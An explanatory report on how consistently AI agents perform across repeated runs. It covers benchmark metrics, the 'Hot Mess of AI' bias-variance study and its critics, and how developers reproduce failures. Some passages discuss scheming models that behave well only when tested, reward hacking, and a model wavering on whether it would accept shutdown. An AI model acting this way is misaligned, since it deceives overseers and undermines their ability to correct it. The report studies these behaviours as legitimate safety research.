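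Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. This inconsistency matters to anyone who has to audit an agent's work or undo part of it, even if the final result is correct.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

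Most agents still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models became much less accurate. Paraphrases did little harm in the multiple-choice tests by Romanou and colleagues, but GAIA gives an agent more freedom. An agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and base all its later steps on what it finds.

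Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better than older models at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. If an agent reports 70 percent confidence in every answer and is right 70 percent of the time, its users still do not know which results to check. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

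### How accuracy affects the consistency score

The newest models on the dashboard are from spring 2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the new models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, so the model's consistency depends heavily on the kind of work.

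The table shows τ-bench airline results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Same mix of actions | Same order of actions | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
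| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Claude 3 Haiku fails four runs out of five, yet its outcome consistency is close to that of GPT-5.2. Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although the study treats its metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 20 percent of runs cannot score below about 0.35, even if its successes are spread evenly over all tasks, because most of its runs have the same outcome, failure. The minimum is the same at 80 percent accuracy, but falls to 0.04 at 60 percent and zero at 50 percent. The dashboard's combined scores for both benchmarks fit this pattern. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 percent, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3 percent accuracy.

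Dividing the variance in the same way as Romanou and colleagues did for prompts removes this effect. If a is the agent's accuracy, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs of the same task is

(1 − outcome consistency) / (4a(1 − a))

This gives about 26 percent for GPT-5.5, 21 percent for GPT-5.2 and 37 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.5 fails much less often than GPT-5.2, but its results are no steadier after adjusting for its higher accuracy. With only 26 tasks, the five-point gap could easily be chance. These figures support the finding that consistency has lagged behind accuracy. They also cast some doubt on the finding about small models, since Haiku's high score comes largely from how often it fails.

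A more basic objection is that models will not need separate measures of reliability once they are accurate enough, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The team agrees that this is true of a perfect model but points out that current models are far from perfect. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability may be improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy. If the trend they had measured by then continued in a straight line, agents would become fully reliable in about three years. They consider this unlikely because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

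### ShellBench and the current models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The agent gets a short request and a folder of realistic files, typically about 190, some of them outdated or contradictory. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion. Code tests grade the other ten.

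*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presented the first results, which covered 12 models and 53,100 runs in November. By December the benchmark had grown to 19 models and 84,600 runs. The models ran in up to five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setting. The table shows averages over harnesses and effort levels for some models.

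| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1 percent of its groups of three attempts. It therefore passed all three attempts in about half of the groups, passed none in a quarter, and had mixed results in the remaining quarter. Its pass^3 would have been 24 percent if every task had been equally hard for it, and 62.5 percent if it had always passed or always failed each task. On this measure GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent B than to agent A, but many tasks would still work for a user one day and fail the next. Across all models, 42.9 percent of single attempts passed, and a third of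 the groups had mixed results.

Two setups with almost the same pass@1 can differ in how often they repeat a success. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 54.6 percent of attempts in the Pi harness and 54.1 percent in Claude Code, but its pass^3 was 41.7 percent in Pi and 33.3 percent in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 ranged from 37.7 percent in Claude Code to 54.7 percent in Codex. Harnesses differ in several ways at once, so these results do not show which part causes the gap.

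Three attempts per task are enough to compare models over many tasks but give little information about any one task. Showing that GPT-6 Astra fails one task less than 0.1 percent of the time would take 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would cost about $3,300 at the benchmark's estimate of $1.10 per attempt.

### Grading errors

A benchmark with a wrong answer key can make a reliable agent look unreliable, or the reverse. An earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. An agent that correctly handles a task with a wrong key every time is marked as failing every time, which lowers its pass^k but gives it perfect outcome consistency on that task. The team found that agents were clearly more accurate on the corrected set than on the full set and that their confidence matched their results better,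 but their consistency did not reliably improve.

In GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file stored next to the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail. The team fixed these problems before publishing its final results. Such faults can also inflate consistency, since a broken tool makes an agent fail in the same way on every run.

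ShellBench's main weakness is its judge. When people rechecked a sample of its decisions on single criteria, they agreed with 250 of 278. The judge was less reliable when it marked a criterion as failed, and people confirmed only 64 of 80 such decisions. Because a run has to meet every criterion, small errors add up. If a judge wrongly failed 2 percent of satisfied criteria at random, a perfect agent on a task with seven criteria would pass a single attempt 87 percent of the time and all three attempts only 65 percent of the time. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation between runs may come from the judge, which graded each run once. The true pass^3 of the best models may therefore be higher than the figures in the table. Having people grade whole runs would show how much higher, but Koc and colleagues did not do this.

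Under strict criteria, a run can also fail even when its main answer is right. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that settled the budget and timing questions. Out of 846 runs, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. Most of the runs would satisfy someone who just wants a dinner reservation, but they might not satisfy someone who needs to check the reasoning.

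### How far the results generalise

The Princeton study used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and the differences between harnesses in ShellBench suggest that another choice of harness could have changed the study's scores. ShellBench covers current models and a wider range of everyday work, but readers cannot tell from its records whether some failures came from the agent, the harness or the servers. Its stored results also confirm the published pass@1 for only 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness. Both projects found many tasks that an agent solves on one attempt and fails on another, and because they used different tasks, models and grading methods, this general finding is much more reliable than any particular score.

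Repeating a fixed task also leaves out some of the variation an agent meets in practice. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, added such variation to three other benchmarks, which cover software repair, data processing and tool calls. They reworded the instructions and changed the task's surroundings, for example by renaming variables in a program, reordering database columns or adding decoy tools. They then used a statistical test to check whether an agent's trajectories on the original and altered versions differed more than chance would explain.

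Agents that coped with reworded instructions often failed when their environment changed. This seems to contradict the Princeton study, where changing data formats did little harm and rewording instructions did more. But the two teams made different changes, and Rabanser and colleagues say theirs covered only a small part of what agents meet in practice. An agent's robustness score therefore depends heavily on which changes the testers tried.

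## Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent that wrongly refunds every 33-day-old order needs a different fix from one that refunds one such order in six. In statistics, bias is the part of an error that stays the same on every run, and variance is the part that changes between runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much each contributes to the errors of several language models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

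### One model, run many times

Statistics textbooks define bias and variance by imagining many models, each trained on its own randomly selected data. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the truth, and variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model many times on the same question. Its answers differ because of sampling and, in the multiple-choice tests, also because the team changed the worked examples placed before each question. The variance measured in those tests therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt.

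Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure runs from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its average answer is right and errors appear only in individual runs. The textbook formula has a third term for noise in the data, which is set to zero here because every answer key is assumed to be correct.

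Suppose the refund agent can only escalate, which is correct, or refund, which is wrong. Write the correct answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). A wrong run then has a squared error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, and a correct run has none. If the agent is wrong with probability q, its average answer is (1 − q, q), and

error = 2q

bias² = q² + q² = 2q²

variance = 2q − 2q² = 2q(1 − q)

error-incoherence = 2q(1 − q) / 2q = 1 − q

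| Chance of a wrong refund | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The agent with the highest error-incoherence in the table is also by far the best. Error-incoherence describes what an agent's errors are like but not how many it makes, so it has to be read alongside the error rate.

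For a set of tasks, the team averages variance and error separately, then divides the variance by the error. Agent A, which has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, scores 0.9. Agent B, which always fails the same tenth of the tasks, scores 0. If each run either passes or fails, the score is the chance that a second run succeeds at a task the first run failed. For a developer, this is the chance that a failure disappears when she tries to reproduce it. In the ShellBench results for GPT-6 Astra, that chance is about 23 percent, so roughly three in four of its failures would happen again on the next attempt.

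On the τ-bench airline tasks, the same calculation, corrected for having only five runs per task, gives about 26 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, which fails far more often.

### More varied errors in longer runs

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025. They collected at least 30 samples for every question or task.

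| Test | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions with four options | Probability given to wrong options |
| MMLU | Answers 5,700 exam questions, 100 from each subject | The same |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs real software in 500 tasks, with up to 250 messages and one hour for each | Unit tests (small automatic checks) with the wrong result |
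| Safety questions | Says, for example, whether it would accept being shut down | Answers other than the one labelled safe |

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten sets of worked examples, with three answers generated for each set. In a check with 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the overall averages stabilized after about 30 answers per question, although the figures for individual questions may not have. The main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version of the decomposition, but the squared version shows the same pattern.

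The team sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster, so error-incoherence rose. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions an agent took. The safety questions showed the same trend with more noise. In an extreme case the team picked out, Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly answered the same question about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers almost every time.

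A model may reason longer because a question is harder, so the team split the runs of each question at the median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much more incoherent. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions than the median differed from the rest in the same way.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget through the provider's settings, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The split within questions compares runs in which the model happened to reason for longer than usual with runs in which it did not, so it does not imply that developers should make models think less.

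### Whether length is the cause

One critic of the paper accepts the correlation but doubts that the split shows much about the models. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two of a question's four options look plausible, while a long chain can end at any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

The arithmetic shows how this could happen. With only two options, a model that is equally accurate in both halves of a question's runs must have the same error-incoherence in both. With more options, it also matters whether the wrong answers agree. If C is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical, the formula becomes

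error-incoherence = 1 − q(1 + C)/2

If the model gets a question wrong half the time, this gives 0.5 when its wrong answers are all the same option and 0.67 when they are spread evenly over three. Part of the gap between short and long runs could therefore come from wrong answers spreading over more options. Comparing C in the two halves would show how much of the gap this explains.

Length may also be a symptom of an early mistake. *Re²* (2026) cut off incorrect responses after 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of their length and had the model continue from there. Once the early reasoning had gone wrong, the model rarely recovered. The paper's hypothesis is that a poor start leads to both a longer response and a wrong answer. If so, cutting the response short would save tokens but not make it correct.

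The best evidence that length itself contributes comes from an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, described in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). They made models reason past their normal stopping point by inserting the word "Wait", and the answers became more varied and less accurate. This may not resemble how a model runs long by itself. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that longer answers were less accurate in some reasoning models, but that length had almost no relation to accuracy in others.

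Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Qwen3 can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights, so he could change only the reasoning. He gave two sizes of the model 1,171 problems from five benchmarks and collected eight answers to each. Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 32-billion-weight model were identical 61 percent of the time without reasoning and 74 percent of the time with it. The pattern held among problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

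This result is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning makes errors more varied, because the two studies measure different things. Althoubi measures only wrong answers, whereas error-incoherence also depends on how often the model is right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning reduced the share of problems the model got wrong more than half the time from 37 to 14 percent. If a model gets a question wrong half the time, raising C from 0.61 to 0.74 lowers its error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.56. But if reasoning also cuts the error rate to 40 percent, error-incoherence rises to 0.65. A model's wrong answers can therefore become more alike while variance makes up a larger share of its error.

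### Questions a model always gets wrong

In the two-answer example, raising the chance of an error on a question from 10 to 40 percent lowers error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.6. Another commenter calls the main result obvious because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and therefore more variance, but the example suggests that more mistakes would lower error-incoherence. The rise that the team measured therefore needs an explanation, and wrong answer keys could be part of it.

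Suppose a test has 1,000 easy questions, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. A good model is marked wrong on those 20 in every run, and it fails each of the other 980 in only 1 percent of runs. A second test has 1,000 hard questions, again with 20 wrong answers in the key, and the model fails each of the other 980 in 30 percent of runs.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
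| Error-incoherence with 20 wrong keys | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Error-incoherence with a correct key | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With a correct answer key, error-incoherence falls as the questions get harder. If the key is wrong on just 20 of 1,000 questions, error-incoherence rises with difficulty instead, because the key's mistakes account for most of the few errors on the easy questions.

Both main types of benchmark in the experiments contain such faults. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in a non-negligible share of the MMLU questions that people rechecked. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI had already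 filtered the benchmark with three experts per problem, so careful checking does not remove every fault. Mistakes can also spread because new benchmarks often reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in later datasets.

Wrong answer keys do not explain every failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mistaken and ambiguous questions from older benchmarks, and leading models still failed some of the simple questions that remained. They also consistently failed certain types of question.

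*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer with greedy decoding and in all 15 random samples. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such errors. If wrong answer keys caused most of these errors, both models would often give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The small overlap suggests that most of the errors came from the model itself.

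Wrong answer keys also can't explain the gap between short and long runs of the same question, because both halves use the same key. They may explain some of the rise from easy to hard questions, and plausible options may explain some of the gap within questions, as the critic argues. Repeating the analysis on carefully cleaned questions and reporting C for each half would test both explanations.

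Other studies show that the mix of repeated and varying errors depends heavily on the task. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 several times on 200 multiple-choice questions that it had to answer with a scientific simulator. The model was always right on 42 questions, always wrong on 40, and inconsistent on the other 118. GPT-4.1 repeated many more of its errors on GPQA. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that the model was confidently wrong on 28 percent of the questions for every person who ran the test.

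*MortarBench* (2026) asked AI mortgage agents each question twice, with a different set of documents each time. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral's model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

The ratios do not support such a strong conclusion, because they also rise when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model fails half the time on a tenth of the questions and 1 percent of the time on the rest, with every run independent. The ratio is then about 12, higher than Gemini's, yet 57 percent of the errors would disappear on a second attempt. *MortarBench* does show that failures cluster on particular questions, which helps a developer decide where to look.

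### Larger models

Larger models do not always fail in more predictable ways. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. On questions that needed little reasoning, the larger models' errors were less incoherent. On those that needed the most, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence rose. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on MMLU.

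Hägele and colleagues stress in their abstract that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this emphasis selective. It points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, and its author thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. Hägele and colleagues themselves call the relationship between size and incoherence inconsistent and say it needs further study.

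Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that two of its three comparisons clearly link greater intelligence with more incoherent errors. For one of those two, the team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer, which is a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The team generated 20,000 paths, each 4,096 steps long, down a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions, and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the next step. Each network then generated its own path down from each of 4,096 starting points.

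The larger networks followed the correct path for longer. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which the team takes as a sign that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. But the networks used greedy decoding, so the variance comes from the different starting points, not from repeating the same run. The result therefore gives little direct evidence about whether a larger language model's failures will be harder to reproduce. The critical post adds that the smallest networks had a large bias because they were incapable, not because they were pursuing another goal.

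The other comparison is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. The raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. The survey records eleven people's opinions of coherence in the everyday sense, which has little to do with whether a model repeats its errors. Of the three comparisons, only the mixed one measured how language models of different sizes answer when asked the same question many times.

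Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, with up to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. The questions were fairly easy tests of factual knowledge, so this fits the pattern for Qwen3 on easy questions. Larger models are therefore likely to make fewer errors on such questions, but a larger share of those errors will probably be repeatable.

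### What the ratio says about danger

The main objection in the critical post is that a ratio is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would have an error-incoherence of almost 1 even though it would rarely fail, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0. Another objection in the post is that the paper uses "incoherent" sometimes in this narrow sense and sometimes in the everyday sense.

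Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken model but still finds a high ratio reassuring. If a model pursues a goal it was not trained for, a high ratio suggests that the goal will differ between runs and over time. This is reassuring about harms that require sustained effort, such as a plan carried out by many copies of a model over months. It is less reassuring when a single action can cause the harm. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's database once in a thousand runs does serious harm despite having an error-incoherence of 0.999.

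The post also claims that the paper rules out deceptive models by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a scheming model would consistently produce an outcome its developers do not want, which would show up as bias. That is true by definition, but a model that behaved well whenever it was being tested would show neither bias nor variance on the test, so the measurements could not reveal it. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct option or a unit test, and reveals little about hidden goals.

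The team's measure counts only differences in the scored outcome, so varied behaviour is not an error in itself. This answers a further objection, that varied behaviour is sometimes the best strategy and an optimal player might therefore look like a hot mess. A good poker player bluffs at random, but if the score is money won over a long evening, a player who bluffs well has little error of either kind. The objection would be fair for a test that marked each bluff as right or wrong.

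The authors accepted some of the criticism and changed their wording. One of them wrote in the discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that parts of the text had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The earlier ICLR conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models become more "incoherent" the longer they reason. The revised version uses "error-incoherence" and limits this claim to their failures. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, but he stands by the main findings.

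The new term is worth using because papers define "incoherence" differently. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other, uses "incoherence" for discrepancies that persist under every wording and "instability" for those that change with the wording. The other paper uses "incoherence" to mean variation.

### Different causes behind the same variance

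Another critic on LessWrong argues that error-incoherence lumps together failures with different causes. In the refund case, the agent may have read the 30-day limit early in the run but stopped taking it into account thousands of tokens later. It may never have opened the policy, although it could have done so with one tool call. Or it may have had all the facts in view and still made the wrong choice. The ratio is the same whichever of these happens on one run in six.

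The critic proposes two tests. The developer first repeats the limit just before the decision. If that prevents the wrong refund, the agent had lost track of the limit. If it does not, she tells the agent to look for missing information before paying. Errors that remain after both changes probably come from bad judgement. The critic expects loss of earlier information to explain most of the rise in long runs, but has not run the tests, and the measurements by Hägele and colleagues cannot confirm this explanation.

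The objection is sound and limits how people can use the measure, but it doesn't undermine the measurements. It also applies to bias. An agent that never opens the policy may wrongly refund every late order, and this consistent error has the same cause as an occasional one. A developer can use error-incoherence to estimate how often a failure will recur, but she still has to find out why it happens.

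### What each kind of error needs

Repeating a decision before acting on it can remove much of the variance. Suppose the refund agent decides each case five times, independently, and the shop follows the majority. If one decision in six is wrong, the majority is wrong in only 3.5 percent of cases. If six in ten are wrong, the majority is wrong in 68 percent, because voting favours the more common answer. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that averaging answers reduced variance and left bias unchanged. The agent has to make all five decisions before the shop sends any money, because the shop cannot easily take it back.

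Running a prompt several times also helps a developer notice errors that vary, because the answers disagree, but it doesn't expose an error that appears every time. Tan and colleagues tested a common method that flags an answer as doubtful if repeated samples differ in meaning. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so guessing would score 50 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method scored 88 percent for errors that varied and 46 percent for errors that repeated. A repeated error is easy to reproduce once someone knows about it, but finding it requires a known correct answer or a check that doesn't depend on the same model.

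To remove bias, developers usually have to change the model or what they train it to do. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. An agent that pays late claims because it misreads dates may need more training on dates. But if its training rewarded it for closing cases quickly, it may have learned to pay late claims because that ends the conversation. More training on the same objective would then make the fault worse, and the developers would have to change the reward. The team therefore wants more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

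Some repeated errors come from the input, which is much easier to change. *Wrong and More Confident* added a misleading detail to exam questions. For models that reason by default, this lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points but hardly changed how consistently they answered. Most of the added error was therefore bias, and deleting the detail would remove it.

The order of the options can have a similar effect. When Ding shuffled them on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but the drop suggests that the model's choices depended partly on an option's position. A preference for one position looks like bias when the order is fixed and like variance when the order changes from run to run. The share of a model's error that counts as repeatable therefore depends on what the tester keeps the same.

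## Whether a failure can be reproduced and traced to a cause

To debug the agent that refunded a 33-day-old order, the developer must first reproduce the failure. How easy this is depends on the kind of error and on how much of the original run she can restore. She then has to find out why the agent issued the refund, which is often harder.

### Bringing a failure back

A consistent error comes back on every attempt, whatever the seed or server. But if the agent pays only one in six 33-day-old orders, the developer has to run the request 17 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the payment again. If a failure happens once in a thousand runs, she needs about 3,000 attempts to have the same chance.

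She can avoid this search if she runs an open model deterministically on her own server, with the original seed and a copy of the shop's database. But the copy has to include everything that affects the run, and it is easy to leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an agent benchmark whose tools fail at random. They restored each state several times with the original seed and compared the restored runs with the uninterrupted one. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the restored environment. Runs restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

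The saved states did not record how many random numbers the original run had used. Suppose a tool fails whenever the next number is below 0.2, and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.1. If the original run had used two numbers when the developer saved it, its next tool call draws 0.1 and fails. Every restored copy starts the sequence again, draws 0.7 and succeeds. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original run. A developer would have missed the problem if she had compared the copies only with each other, or compared only the final scores, which were the same in every case.

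Developers who rent a hosted model can rarely replay a run exactly, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not do it on the one hosted service they tried. As a weaker standard for such cases, they suggest continuing the run many times from the restored state and checking that the results are distributed as they were originally. The developer can then see how often a failure follows from that state, but can't recreate the particular run that failed.

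The outside world may also have changed since the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), experts studied logs of failed agents, some of which had searched the web. The experts had to visit the same websites to judge whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. If a site has changed, they can no longer tell. A harness can prevent this by storing every tool result and returning the stored copy during a replay. This works only while the agent makes the same calls, because a new search has no stored result.

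### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three infrastructure faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | What went wrong | Requests affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some short requests went to servers set up for a one-million-token context window | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; fix released from 4 September |
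| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration sometimes gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not published | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | A fast search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back from 4 September |

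The third fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes lost its most probable token when it ran at temperature zero on Google's TPU chips. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in the fast search. In the refund example, losing "outside" would raise the probability of "within" from 11 to 73 percent.

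This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behavior also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users' reports conflicted because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages then tended to go there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Retrying usually helps when sampling has produced a bad answer, but here the retry often went to the same server.

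Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company says it relied too much on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect. As a rough example, suppose a model passes 90 percent of test tasks normally and 50 percent on a faulty server. If the fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, the overall pass rate falls to 89.7 percent. An evaluator would need about 140,000 runs before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the fault affects 16 percent of requests, about 430 runs before and 430 after are enough. The tests also have to go through the same servers as customers' requests, and Anthropic now plans to run them continuously on its production systems.

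The company opened an investigation in late August because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day the company made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. Privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users had not reported. Specific examples from users helped them separate the faults, and they eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug in the fast search. They never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

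Users could not have told most of these failures from ordinary variation. A stray Thai word is a strong sign that something is broken, but a careless mistake in a program could come from a faulty server or from the randomness in how a model samples its output. Even Anthropic, which had far more information, found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual feedback.

A similar problem occurred in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests.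 Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. They could then correct it like any other bug, because it was in ordinary code.

Some investigations find no single main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI spent a week in autumn 2025 testing possible explanations for complaints about the company's coding agent. The engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. They removed some older machines that performed slightly worse, and found a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. They also found that the agent did worse after repeatedly summarising a long conversation. The team concluded that several small problems and changes in how people used the agent had together led to the complaints.

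### Why there may be no faulty line

In the conventional refund program, the programmer could find the number 60 and change it to 30. A model has no single number that sets the refund period. To score "within" and "outside", the computer multiplies and adds numbers using billions of weights, many of which also help the model translate contracts or write poems. Training adjusted these weights together, a little at a time, and nobody wrote a rule about refund periods. The 11 percent probability of "within" depends on all these calculations and the entire prompt.

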